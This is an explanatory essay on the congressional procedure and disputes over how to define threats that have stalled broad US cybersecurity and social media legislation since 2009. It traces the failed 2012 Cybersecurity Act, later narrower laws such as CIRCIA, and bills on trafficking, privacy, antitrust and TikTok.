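# Why Congress stalls on cybersecurity and social media law despite shared alarm, and what this suggests for AI bills

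## How a bill becomes law, and what it means to define a threat

The United States Congress has worked on broad cybersecurity bills since 2009 and on broad social media bills since 2017. Most of them have failed, although members of both parties have said throughout that cyberattacks and social media do serious harm. Congress has passed narrower laws on both subjects, and its members, similarly worried about artificial intelligence (AI), are now writing bills on it.

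On 2 August 2012 the Senate voted on whether to end debate on the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, a bill to protect the computers that run power grids, water systems and other essential services. Its sponsor, Joseph Lieberman, an independent from Connecticut, said the country was already in a cyber war and inadequately defended. Dan Coats, an Indiana Republican, spoke of an imminent threat to the American people. Both voted yes. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, ranked cyberattack "among the most significant and challenging threats of 21st-century warfare" and voted no. The Congressional Record prints these speeches under *African Growth and Opportunity Amendment Act* (2012), a trade bill the Senate took up the same day. The vote, listed in the Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012), was 52 to 46, eight short of the 60 needed to end debate. Roy Blunt, a Missouri Republican who also voted no, spoke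 again after the vote. In the Record's *Cyber Security* (2012), he predicts that an attack will one day succeed and that Congress will one day pass a bill, and says the bill will be better if it comes before the attack.

Shared alarm means that lawmakers agree something is a serious danger, even if they disagree about what the danger is. To turn that alarm into law, they have to write a bill and get it through a long series of stages.

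### From introduction to signature

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and it lapses unless Congress enacts it within the same two-year term. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by the nonpartisan staff who advise lawmakers, describes the steps that follow a bill's introduction.

A bill first goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker sends it to every committee with jurisdiction (authority to write and report bills) over any of its provisions. One committee takes the lead, and each may work only on its own portion. The Senate usually sends the whole bill to the committee whose subject predominates. Under these rules, technology bills go to many different committees, since a bill about hacked power companies may concern energy, crime, defence, intelligence and homeland security. According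 to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislating on Cybersecurity* (2024), nearly every committee in both chambers has received a cybersecurity bill.

A committee receives far more bills than its members can pursue, and the chair chooses which ones to take up. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and advocates testify. The most important step is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then decide, by majority, whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Senate leaders can skip the markup by placing a bill directly on the calendar under Rule XIV, which is how the 2012 bill reached the floor. McCain argued that a markup would have produced a stronger text with broader support. Harry Reid, the Nevada Democrat who led the Senate majority, pointed out that five committees had already held markups on cybersecurity legislation.

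In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. Most bills pass under suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. For a more contested bill, the leaders use the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats. The committee writes special terms of debate, and the bill then needs only a simple majority. A bill that more than a third of the House opposes can therefore still pass if the leaders are willing to give it the time.

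The Senate has no equivalent. A simple majority cannot force an end to debate on a bill, so the bill's supporters rely on cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes two session days later, and if three-fifths of the membership (normally 60 senators) agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain before a final vote. Supporters may have to win cloture twice, once on whether to take the bill up and once on the bill itself. The 2012 bill cleared the first vote by 84 to 11 on 26 July, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012), a page in a database of congressional votes. A week later, cloture on the bill itself got only 52 votes. Roughly thirty senators, then, were willing to debate the bill but not to end debate on the terms Reid offered. (Reid is among the 46 noes only because a senator on the losing side cannot ask for another vote.) The Senate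 can skip these steps when nobody objects, so any one senator can slow a bill down by objecting.

Both chambers must then pass identical text. They either send amended versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers, to negotiate a single version. In 2012 the House had already passed a bill on information sharing, in which companies and government tell each other about cyberattacks and the companies get legal protection for doing so. Blunt reminded the Senate that even a yes vote on 2 August would have left the differences between the House and Senate bills to settle.

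Finally, the bill goes to the President, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely happens, so a veto threat matters before a bill reaches the President. The White House had threatened to veto the House's 2012 bill over privacy concerns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record.

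A veto point is any stage at which one person or group can stop a bill. A technology bill must get past at least a committee chair in each chamber, the House leadership, any 41 senators willing to block it, the other chamber and the President. There are more veto points if the House splits the bill among several committees.

Lawmakers can get past most of these obstacles by attaching a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass every year or so, such as the annual defence authorisation. The Senate's rules make this easy, because in most circumstances an amendment there need not concern the subject of the bill. House rules do require that, but the Rules Committee can waive the requirement. Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in the White House this way, in a defence act. McCain had pointed to this route in 2012, when he complained that the Senate should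 have taken up the defence bill first because it contained cybersecurity provisions and all 26 members of its committee had supported it. The route works best for modest measures, because few members will block a defence bill over a small provision they dislike. A large, controversial provision puts the whole bill at risk, so leaders tend to remove it.

### Section 230, preemption and sunset dates

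Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects a service that removes posts in good faith. Some lawmakers blame the law for letting harmful posts stay up, while others blame it for letting services take down lawful ones.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" bars them from being stricter. Companies that operate nationally usually want a ceiling. In a 2012 letter to Senate leaders, the trade group TechAmerica asked for one on data breaches, to replace what it called a complex patchwork of state laws with a uniform national standard.

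A sunset date is the day a law expires unless Congress renews it. The trade bill of 2 August 2012, for example, renewed a provision on African clothing exports that was due to lapse in September. Congress had until then renewed the provision every three years without controversy, and nobody opposed it this time either. But Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, objected to how the bill was paid for, and the need for renewal let him hold it up until he got a vote on his amendment. A sunset date therefore forces Congress to return to a subject, but it also gives leverage to anyone with a grievance when the date comes.

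### Defining a threat

To turn alarm into a bill, lawmakers need a threat definition, an agreed statement of what the harm is, who or what causes it, who suffers it and who must act. These four parts draw on political science research about "problem definition". In *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice*, Rochefort and Cobb (1993) called problem definition fundamental to policymaking, from raising an issue to enacting a law, and complained that scholars had left the concept underdeveloped. *Politics of Problem Definition* (1994) describes a persistent conflict over where problems come from, what they mean and, depending on the answers, what kind of solution to seek.

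*Problem Definition*, Imperial's lecture notes for a university course, turns Rochefort and Cobb's scheme into a checklist. It covers how severe the problem is, whether it is growing, what sort of people it affects, whether somebody intended it, whether anyone can be blamed, and whether there is an acceptable and affordable solution. The notes also give a case in which the definition decided the law. American lawmakers treated dirty city air as an environmental problem, so the Clean Air Act imposed technical controls on cars and their emissions. Had they treated the same air as an energy or transport problem, they might have turned to transport planning, the siting of industry and incentives for energy efficiency.

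That checklist covers harm, cause and victim, but it covers who must act only by implication, if at all. The most useful source on that question is the political scientist Deborah Stone's article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", published in Political Science Quarterly (1989). A causal story is an account of how a bad state of affairs came about. Stone argues that people in politics do not choose among such stories only by asking which is true. She calls conflicts over them "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility", in a passage quoted at length in Warnement's *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (2015). Whoever wins the fight also settles who the victims are and who gets to fix the problem.

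Stone sorts the stories into four types, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of an open textbook, lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. In an accidental story nobody is at fault, as with a hurricane. In an intentional story somebody knowingly did the harm. In a mechanical story something else carries out a person's will, and malicious software that spreads by itself is a clear example. In an inadvertent story people acted on purpose but did not foresee or care about the result. The same event can often support more than one of these stories. In 2024 a computer glitch, not an attack, disrupted transport and commerce on a large scale. Someone who thinks nobody could have foreseen it will call it an accident, which leaves no company to regulate. Someone who thinks a software company should have tested its product will call it carelessness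 and can argue for regulating that company.

Suppose hackers break into a power company's computers, cut off a city's electricity for two days and copy the customer records. Each row of the table is a harm framing, meaning one group's way of describing the problem, which favours some remedies over others.

| Framing | Harm | Cause | Victim | Who must act | Law that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
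| Military | An attack on the country | A hostile government | The nation | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Power for those agencies to receive companies' data on attacks and respond |
| Regulatory | Loss of an essential service | Weak defences at the company | People without power | The company, under a regulator | Security standards for utilities |
| Criminal | Break-in and theft | The hackers | The company | Police and prosecutors | New offences and heavier penalties |
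| Privacy | Exposure of personal records | Careless handling of data | Customers | Whoever holds the data | Duties to protect data and notify customers, limits on sharing it |

Senators argued for versions of all four in the 2012 debate, according to the Congressional Record. McCain objected that the bill would take the military and intelligence agencies off the front lines against China, Russia and Iran and make them depend on "less capable civilian counterparts". Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, wanted higher security standards for life-sustaining systems such as electric utilities, with industry in the lead. Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had filed an amendment to make it a felony to damage a computer that controls critical infrastructure. Daniel Akaka, a Hawaii Democrat, was worried about personal data held by the government. He cited a breach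 that had involved 123,000 federal employees, at an agency with no plan for notifying anyone. He proposed requiring agencies to notify people promptly and allowing victims of privacy violations to recover damages for more than financial loss.

Some of these remedies are compatible. Congress could pass Leahy's felony provision and also set standards for utilities, and Leahy voted for cloture despite major reservations about what the bill left out. Other remedies conflict, because a remedy under one framing can be a harm under another. The military law works by moving companies' data to the government quickly and with few conditions, which is what someone concerned with privacy wants to prevent. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, voted no for this reason, saying that the bill did too little to protect internet users' privacy and civil liberties (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Statement on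 Vote Against Cloture of the Cybersecurity Act*, 2012). McCain also voted no, and an amendment that won over one of them might well have driven the other further away.

### Three explanations and a doubt

There are three possible explanations for why so much alarm has produced so few comprehensive laws. One is that lawmakers never agreed on how to define the threat, so a majority wanted to act but no particular measure had majority support. Another is that too many committees shared the subject, and each had jurisdiction to defend and the power to delay bills. The third is lobbying. In 2012, Reid said that Republicans were "taking their marching orders from the Chamber of Commerce", the largest American business lobby.

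There may also be nothing unusual to explain. Most bills on any subject fail, and Congress has passed many cybersecurity laws. The Congressional Research Service counted 465 bills that matched the search term "cyber" between 2013 and 2024, of which 136 passed at least one chamber and 48 became law. The count is rough because it includes bills that deal with cybersecurity only in passing, and it may count only the final act when lawmakers combined several proposals into one defence act. Even so, it suggests that Congress has not been deadlocked on the subject.

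## Cybersecurity bills from 2009 to 2022

Between 2009 and 2012, a group of senators tried to pass a single law covering espionage, crime, lax security at utilities and the theft of personal records. Opponents blocked it twice. Over the next ten years, Congress enacted several of its parts separately, but not the most disputed one, security standards for privately owned infrastructure.

### The first Senate bills and the "kill switch"

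Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Olympia Snowe introduced one of the first broad bills on 1 April 2009. According to Snowe's speech in the 2012 debate, printed in the Congressional Record, the government would have assessed cyber risks, set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could exchange information, invested in research on secure coding, and funded scholarships for students who then worked on the government's defences. A National Cybersecurity Adviser in the White House, subject to Senate confirmation, would have had a leading role. Private companies controlled about 90 percent of the country's digital infrastructure, so the two senators consulted industry closely, and a leading telecoms association praised the result. The Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in early 2010, but it never reached a floor vote.

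A threat definition covers the harm, its cause, its victims and who leads inside the government. The bill mainly settled who would lead. Leaving the rest to the risk assessments probably helped it pass committee without a dissenting vote.

One provision of the original text would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and restrict or shut down internet traffic to and from compromised government or critical infrastructure networks. Critics called this an internet "kill switch", and the sponsors rewrote it before the committee voted. Critics then used the phrase for a second bill, which Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins (a Maine Republican) and Thomas Carper (a Delaware Democrat) introduced in June 2010. It would have created a cybersecurity centre in the Department of Homeland Security and let the President order emergency measures at the most important private systems for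 30 days at a time. Lieberman and Collins replied that a 1934 law already allowed a President to close wire communications in war or under threat of war, and that their bill would narrow this power.

That legal argument is reasonable, but it failed politically. In early 2011 the Egyptian government cut off the internet to suppress protests, and in February Snowe pledged to oppose any such authority in the United States, although her name had been on the 2009 text. By 2012 senators of both parties had agreed to keep any similar power out of the bill. The 2010 bill had specified the harm (the failure of vital systems) and who must act (the owners, on the President's orders). It left the cause open, since the emergency power did not depend on who the attacker was. To anyone worried about government control of speech, letting the President give those orders was itself a harm. The 2010 bill also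 died without a floor vote.

### The White House proposal of May 2011

Harry Reid asked the chairs of the Senate's national security committees to combine their efforts. By his count, at least seven committees held more than 20 hearings on cybersecurity between 2009 and 2012, and senators considered nearly 20 bills. On 12 May 2011 the White House added a seven-part proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2018). It included heavier penalties for computer crime and a single national rule for notifying people whose data had been stolen, both of which Patrick Leahy later pursued in the Senate. The Department of Homeland Security would also have identified the most important infrastructure operators, who would have written security plans for independent auditors to check.

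The proposal combined the military, regulatory, criminal and privacy framings without giving any of them priority. Each part had its own harm, culprit and victim. The proposal was clearer about who must act, giving Homeland Security the central role in most parts. Nearly everyone in Congress could find something in the package to like and something to oppose. Neither chamber voted on it as a whole, though some of its elements appeared in later House and Senate bills.

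House Republicans preferred to legislate piece by piece. In October 2011 a task force of 12 of them, led by Mac Thornberry of Texas, recommended incentives for companies instead of broad regulation. For nuclear, electricity, chemical and water plants, however, it wanted Congress to consider "carefully targeted directives for limited regulation", Insurance Journal reported. On paper, the two parties were not far apart on power and water plants at that point. Cameron Kerry, the Commerce Department's general counsel, thought significant legislation had a good chance of winning approval by March 2012.

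### How mandatory standards became voluntary

In February 2012 Lieberman, Collins, Rockefeller and Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 (S. 2105). Lieberman later explained its central mechanism in a debate reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012). Government and companies in each sector would together draft security practices that set general goals and let each company decide how to meet them. After a fixed period the practices would become mandatory. They would apply only to systems whose failure could cause mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or damage to national security.

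Business groups, led by the Chamber of Commerce, criticized the mandatory standards as regulation, and most Republicans agreed. Collins, who usually argued for lighter rules on business, insisted that these were a matter of homeland security. But the sponsors saw no way to get 60 votes. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, convened a group to look for a compromise, and in July the sponsors introduced a new version, S. 3414. It made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them partial immunity from lawsuits over successful attacks. A National Cybersecurity Council drawn from several departments would assess the risks.

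Opponents did not believe that the standards would stay voluntary. They pointed to section 103(g), which would have required each agency that already regulated critical infrastructure to report every year on why it had not made the standards mandatory in its field. Nine financial industry groups told Senate leaders that the text would "likely create a mandatory regulatory regime". TechAmerica, which welcomed the change of approach, asked the sponsors to strike the word "mandatory" wherever it appeared. Snowe was working with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on a sentence clarifying that the bill changed no agency's existing powers. This looks like a problem that drafting could have solved, but the Senate never voted on their sentence.

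The rewriting also led McCain and Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, to complain that the new version had not been marked up. Collins found this ironic, since her committee had marked up an earlier version and every change since then was an attempt to satisfy the critics.

Meanwhile the sponsors were negotiating with Democrats over the other half of the bill, on information sharing. Existing law left companies unsure whether they could monitor their own networks, warn competitors or pass data to the government without being sued. As Feinstein described it, the bill would explicitly permit all three. Companies would send reports to a single civilian exchange, probably in Homeland Security, which would forward them automatically and immediately to the military and intelligence agencies. A company that shared information in the approved ways would be immune from lawsuits, and in other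 cases it could defend itself by showing good faith. In practice it would be liable only for a knowing violation or gross negligence.

The civilian exchange was a concession to Al Franken, Richard Durbin, Bernie Sanders and other senators who did not want private data going straight to the military. Both General Keith Alexander, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA), and Anthony Romero, who ran the American Civil Liberties Union, praised this part of the bill in October 2012. But Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, expected the exchange to become a bottleneck. He also disliked the limits on using shared information in criminal prosecutions, which reminded him of the barriers between intelligence and police work that the 9/11 Commission had criticised. The sponsors were making concessions to business on standards and to privacy advocates on information sharing, and the privacy concessions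 put off some of the Republicans whom the business concessions were meant to attract. Ron Wyden helped negotiate the privacy changes but still voted no.

### The rival bills

John McCain and Hutchison led the Republican alternative, the SECURE IT Act. Each of its eight sponsors was the senior Republican on a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction over cybersecurity. The bill would have given companies a legal framework for voluntarily sharing threat information with one another and with agencies such as the FBI and the NSA. It would also have updated the security rules for federal computers, supported research and raised criminal penalties. It had no security standards for infrastructure, according to The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time*.

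SECURE IT was similar to the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), which the House had passed by 248 to 168 on 26 April 2012 and the White House had threatened to veto. Hutchison argued that SECURE IT could pass the House and go to the President. She was probably right about the House, but it seems unlikely that a President who objected to CISPA on privacy grounds would have signed SECURE IT.

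| Part of the definition | Cybersecurity Act (S. 3414) | SECURE IT and CISPA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties, catastrophic economic loss or damage to national security | Left open: any cyber threat would count, large or small |
| Cause | Left open: the standards would apply whoever the attacker was | Hostile outsiders whom companies cannot detect without better information |
| Victim | People who depend on power, water, banks and transport | Mainly the companies under attack |
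| Who must act | Owners of critical systems in S. 2105; in S. 3414, only those who volunteered | Nobody: companies and agencies would be free to share |

Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican, described the disagreement similarly before the August vote. He said both sides wanted to protect private companies but differed on whether the government or the companies knew better how to do it.

### Two failed votes

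On the morning of the 52 to 46 vote, 2 August, senators argued mainly about amendments. Lieberman said Republicans had cut their list to 58, some of them unrelated to cybersecurity. Reid complained of amendments on union membership and on repealing the Dodd-Frank banking law, while McCain pointed out that Reid's own first amendment concerned tax cuts. Hutchison objected that Reid meant to take up every available slot for amendments, a tactic senators call filling the tree. Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, predicted the same day that the administration would adopt as much of the bill as it could by executive order (Rosenzweig (2012), in *Cybersecurity Act of 2012*).

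Events over the next three months strengthened the sponsors' case. On 15 August a virus erased the hard drives of 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and replaced the files with images of a burning American flag. In September and October attackers flooded the websites of at least nine large banks with traffic, disrupting each for a day or two before moving on to the next. Then Hurricane Sandy cut off power in the Northeast, and Lieberman cited the outages as an example of what an attack on the grid would feel like. He told the Senate on 14 November that these events were stronger arguments than any he could make.

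The vote that day was 51 to 47. Reid, who had voted no in August for procedural reasons, now voted yes, and Daniel Inouye of Hawaii was absent. Marco Rubio of Florida, who had missed the first vote, opposed the bill in the second. Apart from Reid, the only senator who switched was Dan Coats, who went from yes to no, so two major attacks had not won the bill any converts.

Four Republicans voted for the bill in November: Collins, Snowe, Richard Lugar and Scott Brown. Five Democrats voted against it: Wyden and Jeff Merkley of Oregon, Max Baucus and Jon Tester of Montana, and Mark Pryor of Arkansas. If all five had voted for it and Inouye had been present, supporters would have had 57 votes and still needed more Republicans to win.

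It is hard to tell how far the dispute over amendments decided the outcome. Minutes before the November vote, McCain said that the bill could move forward if the Senate agreed to vote on about five amendments. Lieberman answered that he was sure Reid would allow five, but McCain still voted no. That suggests that procedure was not the whole objection, although Lieberman's last-minute verbal assurance did not bind Reid. Other Republicans clearly objected to the substance of the bill. Grassley did not trust Homeland Security with the job because its programme for securing chemical plants had cost nearly $500 million and, after five years, the department had only begun to approve security plans for more than 4,000 sites. Feinstein, a Democrat, said that she had asked the Chamber of Commerce for better wording on legal immunity and received none. After the vote, Reid declared cybersecurity "dead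 for this Congress".

### The executive order and the NSA disclosures

President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. According to *Cybersecurity Legislation Hearings and Executive Branch Documents* (Tehan 2017), the order relied on agencies' existing regulatory powers and on voluntary cooperation between agencies and infrastructure owners. Some observers thought it a necessary step in the absence of a law, while others feared that it would make a law less likely or bring in regulation under old statutes. On the question of who must act, a President could only direct agencies and invite companies to join in. As Lieberman had warned, an executive order could not give those companies immunity or change the laws that discouraged them from sharing information.

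According to Roll Call's *Cybersecurity Bills Stymied by NSA Controversy*, the order took private-sector standards, the hardest topic of 2012, out of the debate in Congress. That left information sharing, and the House passed a new version of CISPA on 18 April 2013 by 288 to 127, a much wider margin than the year before.

Seven weeks later Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, began to reveal how much data the NSA was collecting on Americans. CISPA's opponents had been asking whether the NSA would receive customers' private data from companies, and now millions of people were asking something similar. General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the two subjects were separate, because one concerned surveillance of terrorists and the other malicious software. The bill was indeed about threat data, but it left open who in the government would end up with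 the data and what they could do with it. After June 2013 few people were willing to trust the government to decide that. The intelligence committees, which would have had to steer the bill, were also busy rewriting the surveillance laws, and the Senate never voted on CISPA.

### The narrower laws of 2014 and 2015

On 18 December 2014 Obama signed five cybersecurity bills. One confirmed the role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, in developing voluntary standards with industry. Another gave Homeland Security's existing cybersecurity centre a basis in law, and a third updated the rules for securing federal computers. The remaining two dealt with the department's cyber workforce, and one of them was part of a bill on Border Patrol agents' pay. All five settled who does what within the federal government. They did not address the other three parts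 of the definition, and did not need to, because they gave private companies no new duties.

Congress returned to information sharing in 2015. The House passed two bills in April, one from its Intelligence Committee by 307 to 116 and one from its Homeland Security Committee by 355 to 63. The Intelligence Committee's bill protected companies from lawsuits only if they removed personal information before sharing. On 27 October the Senate passed its own version, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, by 74 to 21. Negotiators from the three committees behind these bills merged the texts and put the result in a spending bill, so no member cast a separate vote on the final wording. Obama signed it on 18 December 2015.

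The law defined the information that companies could share and made Homeland Security the main point of entry, which was close to what Lieberman's side had wanted in 2012. Like McCain's bill, it set no standards for infrastructure. It attributed the problem to attackers who exploit the lack of communication among their victims. It did not specify how much harm was too much or, since sharing was voluntary, who had to act. It was set to expire in 2025, which later led to lapses.

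The Act surely went from 52 votes to 74 partly because Congress had dropped the standards, but other things had changed too. Republicans had controlled the Senate since January 2015, so their leaders decided what reached the floor. Large data thefts from Sony Pictures and the government's own personnel office had made the subject more pressing, and the executive order had given supporters of standards some of what they wanted.

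### The incident-reporting law of 2022

Voluntary sharing had a weakness that two attacks exposed. In December 2020 the security company FireEye discovered that hackers, whom the government later identified as Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used software from a company called SolarWinds. They had been inside several federal departments for months. The government found out because FireEye chose to tell people. Then in May 2021 criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for several days, drivers queued for petrol, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It had contacted the FBI, and it was the FBI that brought in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that Congress had created in 2018 to protect such systems.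 (The 2015 law has the same initials.)

Lawmakers of both parties responded with bills to make reporting compulsory, but they differed on which companies the rules should cover and how fast they should have to report. The House put its version into the annual defence bill in September 2021, but the final bill in December left it out. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, had wanted to limit the requirement to critical infrastructure so that it would not fall on small businesses, and negotiators reached an agreement only after the deadline for the defence bill had passed. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Senate unanimously passed a reporting bill. Congress then attached the reporting provisions to a government spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March.

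The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) requires companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes this as a move from a voluntary system to a mandatory one. CIRCIA is the first measure in this history to place a general duty on private owners of infrastructure. The duty is much lighter than the one in S. 2105, because it does not require companies to improve their defences.

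The Act set the reporting deadlines and the recipient of the reports. It did not need to name a cause, because the duty applies whoever the attacker is. Even so, Congress left CISA to decide by regulation, within some minimum criteria, which incidents do enough harm to count as substantial and which companies in the critical sectors must report them. Scott's objection had been about these same questions.

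The agency has found it no easier. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, and many commenters wanted it to cover less, cost less and fit better with other federal agencies' reporting rules. CISA then missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for a final rule. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay, and by July 2026 CISA was aiming for September. According to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that month that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

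CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026 without publishing the text. The law firm Wiley advised companies in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that this was one of their final chances to press for changes, and suggested raising the scope of covered companies and reportable incidents, among other points. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending on 10 November. More than four and a half years after Biden signed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

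## Social media and platform bills from 2017 to 2026

Members of Congress have mostly addressed the harms of social media one at a time, unlike the sponsors of the 2012 cybersecurity bill. The closest to a general bill was a 2023 proposal by Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, for a commission to license and police the largest platforms. It never got a committee vote. Other members wrote separate bills on sex trafficking, data privacy, market power, foreign control, intimate deepfakes and children's safety, and Congress has passed a major law on three of these six subjects.

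### Sex trafficking

Backpage.com, a classified advertising website, carried advertisements for sex with trafficked women and children. Three women whom traffickers had sold through the site when they were minors sued the company. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out their case, ruling that Section 230 protected Backpage because users had written the advertisements. The judges added that any remedy would have to come from Congress. A Senate investigation led by Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, found in January 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to remove words that showed the people being sold were children.

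Portman's bill, introduced that August, would have let victims sue websites that knowingly assisted sex trafficking and let states prosecute them. A House committee approved a bill by Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, that instead created a new federal crime of running a website with intent to promote prostitution. The House added Portman's text to Wagner's and passed the combined bill by 388 to 25 on 27 February 2018. The Senate passed it by 97 to 2 on 21 March, and President Trump signed it on 11 April. Ron Wyden, who had co-written Section 230, was one of the two senators who voted no. He predicted that the change would be ineffective and have harmful side effects.

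He had a point about the bill's effectiveness. Federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage five days before Trump signed the bill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new offence by March 2021.

The law remains the only major cut Congress has made to Section 230. Graham and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a similar exception for images of child sexual abuse in 2020. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it three times between 2020 and 2023 with no votes against, but the full Senate never voted on it.

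### Data privacy

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. California passed its own privacy law three months later, so anyone writing a federal law had to decide whether to override it. The leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee wrote rival bills in 2019. Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, wanted to bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones and to let only government officials enforce the law. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted to let states set stricter rules and give individuals a right to sue.

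The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise in which Republicans accepted a limited right to sue and Democrats accepted that the bill would displace most state privacy laws. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote it with Wicker and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for a list of permitted purposes, and let people see, correct and delete what a company held on them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 on 20 July 2022, with two California Democrats voting against it.

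Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California said in September that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she did not bring it to the floor. Cantwell, who by then chaired the Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak and did not take it up either.

Cantwell had been the most important Senate opponent of the 2022 bill, but the successor she and McMorris Rodgers produced in April 2024, the American Privacy Rights Act, did worse. It cleared a House subcommittee in May, and McMorris Rodgers then cancelled the full committee's markup at the end of June, according to Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch* (2024). Republican House leaders opposed it, and civil rights groups had turned against a redraft that dropped its rules on discriminatory algorithms. House Republicans tried again in April 2026 with a pair of bills to create a single federal standard, according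 to *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

### Market power

House investigators concluded in October 2020 that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had all abused their dominance. The House Judiciary Committee approved six bills in response in June 2021. The most drastic, which could have forced the companies to sell parts of their businesses, passed the committee 21 to 20.

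The Senate's bills were narrower and had wider support. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Charles Grassley, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depend on them. Amazon could not have ranked its own brand of batteries above a rival's merely because it was Amazon's. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 to 6 on 20 January 2022. Two weeks later it voted 20 to 2 for the Open App Markets Act, which would have made Apple and Google allow other app stores and payment systems on their phones.

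Klobuchar said she had 60 votes for her bill, but nobody can check because Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the majority, never scheduled a vote on either bill. Some of the support was also uncertain, because several senators who voted yes in committee said they wanted changes before a final vote. Congress did pass two small antitrust measures in the spending law of December 2022. One raised the fees companies pay to notify the government of very large mergers, and the other let state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the courts where they filed them.

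### Foreign control

Congress's first concern about social media in this period was Russia. In October 2017, after Facebook disclosed that Russian operatives had bought political advertisements, Klobuchar, Mark Warner and John McCain introduced the Honest Ads Act. It would have extended the disclosure rules for political advertising on television to online advertising. Neither chamber passed it as a separate bill.

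Attention then moved to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Members feared that the Chinese government could use it to collect Americans' data or influence what Americans saw. Trump tried to ban the app by executive order in 2020, but courts blocked the ban. Congress barred it from federal employees' work devices in the same December 2022 spending law. In March 2023 Warner and John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, proposed letting the Commerce Department review technology from a group of hostile countries. Critics in both parties thought this gave the department too much power, and the bill never got a committee vote.

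A year later, on 5 March 2024, Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a much more specific bill. It named ByteDance and TikTok, and it barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless ByteDance sold it. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it two days later by 50 to 0, and the House passed it on 13 March by 352 to 65.

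The bill might have stalled in Cantwell's committee, which was in no hurry. House leaders gave ByteDance more time to sell, as Cantwell had wanted, and packaged the bill with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The House passed the part with the TikTok measure by 360 to 58 on 20 April, the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18 on 23 April, and President Biden signed it the next day. The package also banned data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries or companies they control, a measure the House had approved by 414 to 0 in March. Congress therefore passed a limited privacy law in 2024 that applied only to sales to foreign buyers.

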